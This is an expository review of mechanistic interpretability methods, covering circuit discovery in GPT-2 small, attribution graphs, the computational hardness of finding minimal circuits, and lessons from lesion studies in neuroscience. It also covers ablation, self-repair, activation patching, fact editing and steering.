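This score should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The scores were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. When they built K one head at a time, always choosing a head that raised the score, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the effect they were explaining. Most of the sets built this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

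Minimality requires each head to make a difference once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head met this requirement, but for some the difference was only about 1% of the original 3.56.

They also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but the head-by-head search found similarly large failures in both circuits. The results therefore support the larger circuit over the smaller one, but do not show that it includes exactly the right heads.

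The circuit's boundary also depends on which parts of the model the researchers left in place. The main experiments kept every feed-forward layer intact. In early checks, the model could still do the task when the researchers removed any single feed-forward layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. So the 26 heads are a circuit only in the sense that they do most of the task when every feed-forward layer is also running.

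Still, an incomplete circuit diagram can evidently be right about something important, since this one led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With another "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behave in these sentences in ways their analysis doesn't cover.

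### Drawing a new graph for every prompt

Tracing heads by hand took a lot of work for one kind of sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a more automatic method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The method produces what they call attribution graphs, whose nodes are learned features. Each graph describes how the model chose one token in response to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps.

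1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the original model on a prompt, copy its attention weights and rescaling factors, and hold them fixed. Wherever the features reproduce a layer imperfectly, they add the missing part as an "error node". The resulting replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
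3. With those numbers fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If a source feature s has activation aₛ and the total weight of the paths from it to a target t is w, the edge between them has strength aₛ × w.
4. They remove weak nodes and edges, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Then they group related features by hand.

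The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this path in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of Texas as an intermediate step.

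The same graph also had edges leading directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they studied had several such parallel routes. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, some features promoted "basketball" because of Jordan, and others promoted it because the question contained the word "sport". There may be no single path that can be called the circuit for the answer.

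Lindsey and colleagues compare their approach to producing a "wiring diagram" of the brain. But a brain's wiring diagram shows the connections available for everything an animal does, while an attribution graph shows the influences on one token. A diagram of the connections that hold across prompts would be closer to the biological kind. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such connections but found most of them hard to understand outside a few areas such as arithmetic.

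One acknowledged limitation of the replacement model is that it copies the attention weights, so a graph can't explain why the model attended where it did. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but omits the more interesting step, in which an attention head found that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War started from the fact that option B was correct, without explaining how the model determined this.

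Error nodes are another gap in the graphs, because nobody can interpret them. When a model refused a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why it refused. Without error nodes or copied attention weights, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which were chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. The graphs also show only active features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature is inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are on by default in conversations, and recognising a famous name turns them off.

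A replacement model could reproduce every activation of the original and still compute them by different steps. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies one cause. In a toy model with known steps, transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the penalty that keeps features sparse could encourage this. In the Dallas example, a Dallas feature would then write "Austin" directly into a later layer, skipping Texas. The direct edges in that graph could therefore reflect a real shortcut in Haiku or come partly from the transcoder.

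Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia. The graphs are best used as Lindsey and colleagues use them, to generate hypotheses for experiments on the original model.

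### Several circuits for one behaviour

A small network is enough to show how two different circuits can both be right. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and suppose the network should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four units:

a = ReLU(x − y), b = ReLU(y − x), c = ReLU(x + y), d = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The network answers "yes" if a + b + c − 2d is more than ½. This sum is 2 when the inputs x and y differ and 0 when they are equal, so the network is always right. If we set c and d to zero, the sum becomes a + b, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, so the answers stay the same. If we set a and b to zero instead, the sum becomes c − 2d, which has the same values. One researcher could report that the network compares its inputs, and another that it counts the ones and corrects the count when there are two. Their circuits share no units, yet both are perfectly faithful.

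The completeness test would detect this, because the network still works after either circuit is removed. But it would not show whether units a and b are doing subtraction or logic ("x without y, or y without x"), because both descriptions fit every input the task allows.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of ambiguity by listing every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports that they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fit one circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the ambiguity arose both when researchers found a circuit and then interpreted it, and when they chose an algorithm and then looked for it in the network.

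Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. In one very sparse circuit, no single edge was indispensable. These findings suggest that even large models doing realistic tasks may not constrain a circuit to one structure.

Yavuz's experiments responded to a demonstration in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when 18 units related to the film are removed. Removing 18 random units has little effect. Yavuz asked how many of the units in such a group are needed, using three smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and gave them the activations they have on the simpler question of who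 the main character is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random units never did.

Because 12 units have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. Changing the preferred answer rarely required all 12 units. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four, seven or eight units, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer.

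These results resemble the four-unit network above, but they don't show that the models contain two complete mechanisms. The units' effects roughly added up, which could explain the results, since an answer changes once the score difference passes zero. Suppose each of 12 units reduces the difference by ½. If the difference starts at 2, any five units are enough to change the answer, so it is easy to find two separate groups of five. If it starts at 4, nine units are needed, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. Yavuz found the pattern this predicts. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the starting difference was below 4, and in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. Finding units that change the answer is therefore a poor way to identify a mechanism, because the number of units needed depends partly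 on how sure the model was.

The groups transferred well to other wordings of the same question, but not to other questions. The same 12 units typically reduced the score difference by 9–18% on a different question, compared with 150–190% on their own question. Each group therefore seems specific to its subject matter rather than a reusable part for answering two-step questions. However, the models were small, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last position of the prompt. A shared mechanism could still operate earlier in the text or among units outside the group.

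### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

If many circuits are faithful, an obvious way to choose among them is to look for the smallest. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation this search requires grows with the size of the network.

A circuit is sufficient for a given input if the network gives the same output on that input with every other unit set to zero. Suppose we want to know whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size, such as 50 units. A network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ subsets, too many to try. Some problems with too many candidates to check can still be solved quickly, as when satellite navigation finds the shortest route without trying every route. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that the circuit problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that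 solved every case of it in reasonable time could also solve many notoriously hard problems in scheduling, logic and packing, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

For one input, a proposed circuit is at least easy to check by running it. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking it seems to be infeasible in general. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one set of examples often fail on others. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

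Adolfi and colleagues also found useful problems that are easy to solve. One is finding what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. The search starts with the whole network and switches off units one at a time until the output changes. The units still on just before the change form a sufficient circuit. This circuit can't do without the last unit switched off, but any of its other units may be superfluous. The researchers suggest that a popular automatic method, which also removes components one by one, often finds quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results can be informative and yet vary so much with the settings. Searching for units that respond only to one concept is also easy, because each unit can be checked separately.

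These proofs concern the worst case. If the common belief about NP-complete problems is right, they show that no fast method works for every network, but they don't show that the networks people train are among the difficult ones. Software routinely solves large NP-complete logic problems because real cases usually have structure it can exploit. Trained networks might have such structure too. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. The difficulty also depends on the choice of nodes, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads but tens of thousands of feed-forward units.

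How hard circuits are to find also has no bearing on whether a circuit already found is correct, or on how many circuits there are. A network could have exactly one smallest circuit that is very hard to find, or thousands of good ones that are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze" interpretability, and recommend choosing questions that are answerable and useful.

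### The same algorithm in different heads

A list of attention heads from GPT-2 small would have little lasting value if every model did the task differently. Wang and colleagues briefly examined the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to the names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. Merullo and colleagues (2024) later concluded that the two models use the same circuit.

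Another 2024 study, by Tigges, Hanna and others, examined the Pythia models, a family trained in the same way at different sizes. Sun and Toneva report that these models had a consistent circuit for the task at every size, but that it differed from GPT-2's and used more components in larger models. Tigges, Hanna and others also followed the models through training and found that the heads filling a role could change while the overall algorithm (find the repeated name, then avoid it) stayed the same.

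Sun and Toneva tried to detect whether two models share an algorithm without first describing it. They make variants of one model by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They check whether the model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the second model. If they always do, the score is 0. If the second model is just as close as the variants, the score is 1. They tested this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10. Networks that sorted the list scored 0.01 on average when compared with networks that counted its entries.

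On the task with Mary and John, the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings but isn't entirely independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to choose which parts to alter. Models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their internal vectors similar for reasons unrelated to this task.

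If the results hold, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply some of what they learn to a large one. But they could not assume that a GPT-2 model works the same way, even though it completes the same sentences. McCulloch and Pitts described this situation with their illusion of heat, in which differently wired nets produce the same behaviour. The results support only a modest version of the universality claim in *Zoom In*.

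### Importing tools from network neuroscience

Neuroscientists who study brains as graphs faced related problems. They count hubs (nodes with unusually many connections), modules (groups of nodes connected mainly to each other) and motifs (small patterns of connection that recur), and have learned that these counts can easily mislead. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes bringing these tools into interpretability as "a disciplined import rather than a loose brain analogy".

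The proposal requires researchers to agree first on what it calls a graph contract for transformers. Some such agreement is clearly necessary, because a hub among attention heads may not exist in a graph of units or learned features, and an edge could stand for a fixed weight or for an influence on a single prompt. The proposal also imports null models, which are comparison graphs without the organisation researchers hope to find.

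One motif in the attribution graphs shows why null models matter. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Texas features promote "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin". Biologists call this pattern a feedforward loop, and it is common in living cells. But in a transformer, any feature can influence almost any later one, so such loops should be common anyway. Suppose 100 nodes are in a fixed order, and each earlier node connects to each later one with a probability of 0.1. There are 161,700 ways to choose three nodes, and each trio forms a loop with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so a random graph will have about 162 loops on average. Finding 150 in a real graph of the same size and density would therefore be no reason to think that training had made them more common.

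*A Path Already Walked* lists eight ideas from network neuroscience that could be tested in transformers, together with the results that would count as failure. It reports no transformer experiments and does not assume that findings about brains will carry over.

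## What does removing a part show about what it does?

To trace the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for names, Wang and colleagues disabled attention heads and measured how much worse the model did. Neurologists have long reasoned in a similar way. In 1861, Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could say almost nothing except "tan". Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that people need this area to produce speech.

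If one patient fails at one task and succeeds at another, the first task may just be harder, so that damage almost anywhere would have affected it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient has the opposite pattern. Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953, could repeat a list of digits normally but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. K.F., a patient whom Shallice and Warrington described in 1970, could repeat only about two digits but had normal long-term memory. Difficulty can't explain both cases, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Most researchers concluded that short-term and long-term memory depend on at least partly separate systems.

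### Interventions on a network

Researchers have more options with a network than with a brain because they can set an activation to any value. The table gives the usual choices for a component whose normal activation is a.

| Intervention | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the output depend on this component producing anything? |
| Mean ablation | The average of a over many inputs | Does it matter how the activation on this input differs from the average? |
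| Resample ablation | The activation on some other, unrelated input | Does it matter that the activation came from this input? |
| Activation patching | The activation on an input chosen to differ in one respect | Is this component enough to carry that difference to the output? |
| Steering | a + αd, for a direction d and a strength α | What does the model do with more of this direction? |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses landmarks to illustrate patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

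*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant value, from soft ones, which replace the rule that determines it. Ablation and patching are hard interventions because the component's activation no longer depends on the current input. Steering is a soft intervention because the activation still varies with the input, but around a different level.

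All of these ablations can put a network into a state it never normally enters. Suppose a unit's activation is near 0 for singular nouns and near 10 for plural ones. Zero ablation gives every noun the value of a singular one, so the unit will seem to matter only for plurals. Mean ablation sets the unit to about 5, a value that no noun produces. Resample ablation uses realistic values, but they often conflict with the other units in the layer, creating combinations that may never normally occur. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the model was never trained on such states, so it can behave erratically in them. If an ability disappears after an ablation, the model may have needed the component's information, or the unusual value may have disrupted later layers that could have worked without that information.

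### Objections from neuroscience

In 1961, the psychologist Richard Gregory compared the brain to a radio. Removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but the howl is what the remaining parts do without the resistor, and it doesn't show that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. To work out what the resistor contributes, an engineer has to know how the radio works. A researcher who damages part of a brain to see what changes doesn't yet have that kind of knowledge about the brain and is hoping to get it from the experiment.

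Martha Farah (1994) identified a related assumption, which she called locality, that the undamaged parts of the brain carry on as before. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of animals but can still describe tools. If locality holds, this suggests that the brain has a separate store for living things. Farah and McClelland had built a network that stored visual and functional properties in separate groups of units but did not separate living from non-living things. Its living things had relatively more visual properties, so damage to the visual units harmed its knowledge of living things most. The damage also harmed its knowledge of their functional properties, because the intact functional units had relied on support from the visual ones.

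Double dissociations can mislead in the same way. David Plaut (1995) discussed a network that went from the spelling of a word to its meaning. Direct connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a group of "clean-up" units then corrected it. Damage to the direct connections harmed abstract words more, whereas severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more. Both parts of the network processed every word, but someone who saw only these results might infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The double dissociation correctly indicated that the two sites contributed differently, but it didn't show what the difference was.

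Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a model of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus. They found that every standard form of lesion reasoning, including double dissociation, readily led to assigning functions to the wrong structures. They also considered how damage to the visual cortex on one side can make a cat ignore half of what is in front of it, and how further damage to a midbrain structure on the other side can restore its responses. The usual reasoning would imply that the midbrain structure's function is to stop the cat from noticing things.

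In a small network that reproduced the effect in cats, Young and colleagues still worked out what each part contributed by combining the lesion results with knowledge of the connections. This is encouraging for interpretability because researchers know every connection in a language model. But Young and colleagues considered such knowledge necessary but not sufficient. Lesion experiments on a simulated microprocessor, whose wiring is also fully known, have since supported their caution.

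### Temporary silencing and permanent damage

Neuroscientists can now switch cells off for minutes or milliseconds, but this can be more misleading than destroying them, as Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how they came across the problem. They had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. They then used an injected drug to temporarily shut off neurons in a part of the motor cortex involved in paw movement. The rats could no longer do the task, as one would expect if the area controlled it. But an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, so the team permanently destroyed that part of it and tested the rat ten days later. It pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the damage.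 The team found the same result in further rats.

The researchers' explanation is that other areas can control the lever presses without the motor cortex, but a sudden change in the input they receive from it disrupts them. They found something similar in zebra finches. Nif, a small region of the bird's brain, connects to cells crucial for singing. Silencing Nif with the drug ruined the birds' songs at once, yet birds can sing after losing Nif permanently. In adult birds, the disruption lasts only hours to days, according to *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird*.

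Recovery doesn't always mean the missing part was irrelevant, because the brain may have found another way to produce the behaviour. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory cells in another part of the finch's song system. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered a song very similar to the original, although some activity in that region remained abnormal. Relearning is a less likely explanation for the rats, which recovered without practice. Sudden disturbances don't always spread, either. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), 200-millisecond pulses of light aimed at the endings of Nif cells caused no measurable change in the songs of four birds.

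Ablation in a language model is closer to the drug than to a lesion, although researchers often compare it to a lesion. The model's weights stay the same, so ablation can disrupt later layers that would have learned to do without the component with further training. Removing the component and then training the model further would be the counterpart of a long-term lesion. If performance recovered, the researcher would have to ask, as with the finches, whether the component had been unnecessary or the model had replaced it.

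Comparing two interventions can show more than either does alone, as in an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, the activity of cells at the front of the motor cortex in both hemispheres predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced it in both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other. If they had silenced only one hemisphere, they might have concluded that the plan was stored somewhere else.

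Even a clear effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a brain area does. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) reports that silencing the same part of the cortex for 0.6 seconds in 14 mice shifted when they licked by 0.47 seconds on average. The researchers did not treat this as proof that the area keeps time, and went on to record its cells during the silencing. They also had to limit how strongly they silenced the area, because strong silencing caused a rebound of activity that could itself trigger licking.

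### Two parts that can each do the job

The mouse experiment is an example of redundancy. Suppose a system has two parts and works if at least one of them is intact. Removing either part alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters.

*Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two structures in the primate brain, one in the frontal lobe and one in the midbrain, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing either one causes only temporary deficits, but losing both causes lasting ones.

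Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way of dividing the credit between parts that work together. One adds the parts in every possible order, notes how much each part improves the result when it joins, and averages. Let v be 1 if the behaviour occurs with a given set of parts and 0 if it doesn't. For two parts, the credit for A is:

credit for A = ½ [v(A alone) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(B alone)]

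In the redundant system this is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½, and B also gets ½. This is more sensible than the zero each part gets from single removals. But the credit doesn't show how the parts work together, because A would also get ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½ if the system needed both parts.

| | Each part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Behaviour remains | Behaviour fails |
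| Remove B | Behaviour remains | Behaviour fails |
| Remove both | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

The full set of removals distinguishes these two systems, but it can't distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Both parts might be active all the time, or A might produce the behaviour alone while B stays inactive, taking over only if A is missing. The results in the first column and the Shapley values would be the same in both cases, although in the second case B contributes nothing to the normal behaviour. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to observe the parts while the system is intact.

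Four claims that people often run together come apart here:

- A part is **causally relevant** if changing it makes a difference in at least some circumstances. A and B both qualify, because removing either one matters once the other is gone.
- It is **necessary** if the behaviour fails without it while everything else stays in place. Neither A nor B is necessary.
- It is **sufficient**, given the rest of the system, if the behaviour survives when the part is there and the alternatives are not. Both are sufficient.
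- It **performs the function** if what it does in the intact system is what produces the behaviour. A silent backup does not.

A necessary part may not perform the function either. A radio can't play the news without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't tune in the station. GPT-2 small failed at the names task without its first feed-forward layer, but this is poor evidence that the layer picks names. Hu and colleagues recommend saying exactly which operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting what an intervention should affect and what it should leave unchanged. Wang and colleagues did this when they changed the position of a repeated name separately from the name itself.

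### Backup in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the second kind of redundancy in a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds directly to the score of the model's answer, which can be calculated because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Its total effect is how much the score changes when its output is removed and the later layers run without it. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer might also break later layers that use its output.

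Across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. For disabled layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backup heads they found resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

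Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect, now usually called self-repair, in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later heads of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

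Part of this repair involves no other component taking over. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to some S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

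Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributed 0.2, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.2 = −0.004. The head seems almost useless because the 2% rescaling nearly cancels the loss of its contribution. With a ratio of 1.05, removing the head would raise the score by 0.29.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head, on the words where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those words with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They therefore advise against zero ablation, or suggest holding the divisor fixed. By a rough estimate, rescaling made up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

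Part of self-repair comes from rescaling, which is a side effect of arithmetic. The researchers had at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves on purpose, a reading that the name "self-repair" encourages. Another part of the effect comes from units that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

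Some backup does look like a second component taking over the job. Rushing and Nanda found that the "backup" name movers in GPT-2 also copy names in other kinds of text, even with no head removed. They suggest that each layer may improve the draft answer in the residual stream where it can. On this account, if one head doesn't copy the name, the name is still missing from the draft, and a later head that can copy it does so. This explanation must be incomplete, because heads with more basic jobs, such as the induction heads, don't seem to have backups.

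Partial self-repair may not be a serious problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if an ablation shows only a third of their effect. But components near the cut-off may end up on the wrong side of it, and complete self-repair would hide a component altogether.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly cancel one another even without intervention. In five of seven families of open models, a layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other like this. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar,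 as in self-repair.

Their proposed explanation is that one layer produces several possible interpretations and the next uses more of the context to remove the wrong ones. For the final "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce the interpretations "hundreds", "thousands" and "millions", and the next might keep only "millions". They did not test this directly. Such corrections also can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but was one of the two model families without the pattern. Still, the finding complicates any claim about what a layer contributes, because the next layer removes some of its output.

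### Patches that open a new route

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Patching can do the opposite, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a network of three hidden units. An input x produces activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

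The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose we patch values from the second set into the first. Patching only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching only the second unit also changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs. But patching along the direction halfway between these two units raises the sum of their activations from 1 to 5 and keeps the difference at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. This happens because the patch uses variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

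Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name, in a feed-forward layer that seemed to play little part in the names task. Patching along the best direction reduced the right name's lead by 47%, but patching the whole layer, which ought to transfer at least as much information, increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank from 47% to 14%. They called the original 47% effect an interpretability illusion. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 141%, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average, and that reduction fell only to 128% in a similar test.

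Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such results discoveries about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. Their example is the third unit in the toy network. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

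This example doesn't work as a counterexample, because the vector is shorter than 1 and Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. With a vector of that length, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the suspicious direction passes too, because when there is only one output, any direction that can affect it will pass. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge the test. The test can be informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 numbers.

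Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection about the size of the effect. The 47% patch made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, even though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so a component that does half of it matters even if it can't change the answer alone. That is a fair point about components that do share the job, but we can't tell from the 47% whether this layer is one of them.

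No input makes the toy network produce activations of (3, 2, 1). The patch shows that a direction can change the answer, but showing that the model normally uses that direction requires other evidence, such as the effect of patching the whole layer.

### Where to edit a fact

If researchers can locate a fact in a model, that would seem the obvious place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. To locate a fact they used causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

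tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

They then edited the model with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

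The average edit success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict at those layers. However, the conclusion also held for other editing methods and measures of success. Hase and colleagues then designed a task to match tracing as closely as possible, training the edited model to give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

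Causal tracing may still find where a fact is stored despite these results, and Hase and colleagues still consider it a reasonable method. Tracing identifies activations that can restore a true answer, but editing needs weights that can force a false one, and those weights may be in a later layer that overrides the fact after the model retrieves it. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it could work by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that never held the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

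### Steering as stimulation

Steering adds activity instead of removing it, much as an electrode does in a brain. Electrically stimulating either of the two structures that control eye movements makes the eyes move. This shows that each structure can cause the movement, but an animal looking around normally may rely on one or both. Bence Ölveczky, who led the experiments on rats and finches, made the same point about stimulation with light, which may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Stimulating the rats' motor cortex with light also disrupted their lever pressing, even though they could do the task without that part of the cortex.

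In 2024, researchers at Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge, but weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths, since no text would have activated it so strongly. Combining steering with ablation gives better evidence. If adding a direction produces a behaviour and removing it from normal runs prevents that behaviour, the model probably uses the direction. If removal has no effect, the model may still use it, because a backup could have taken over.

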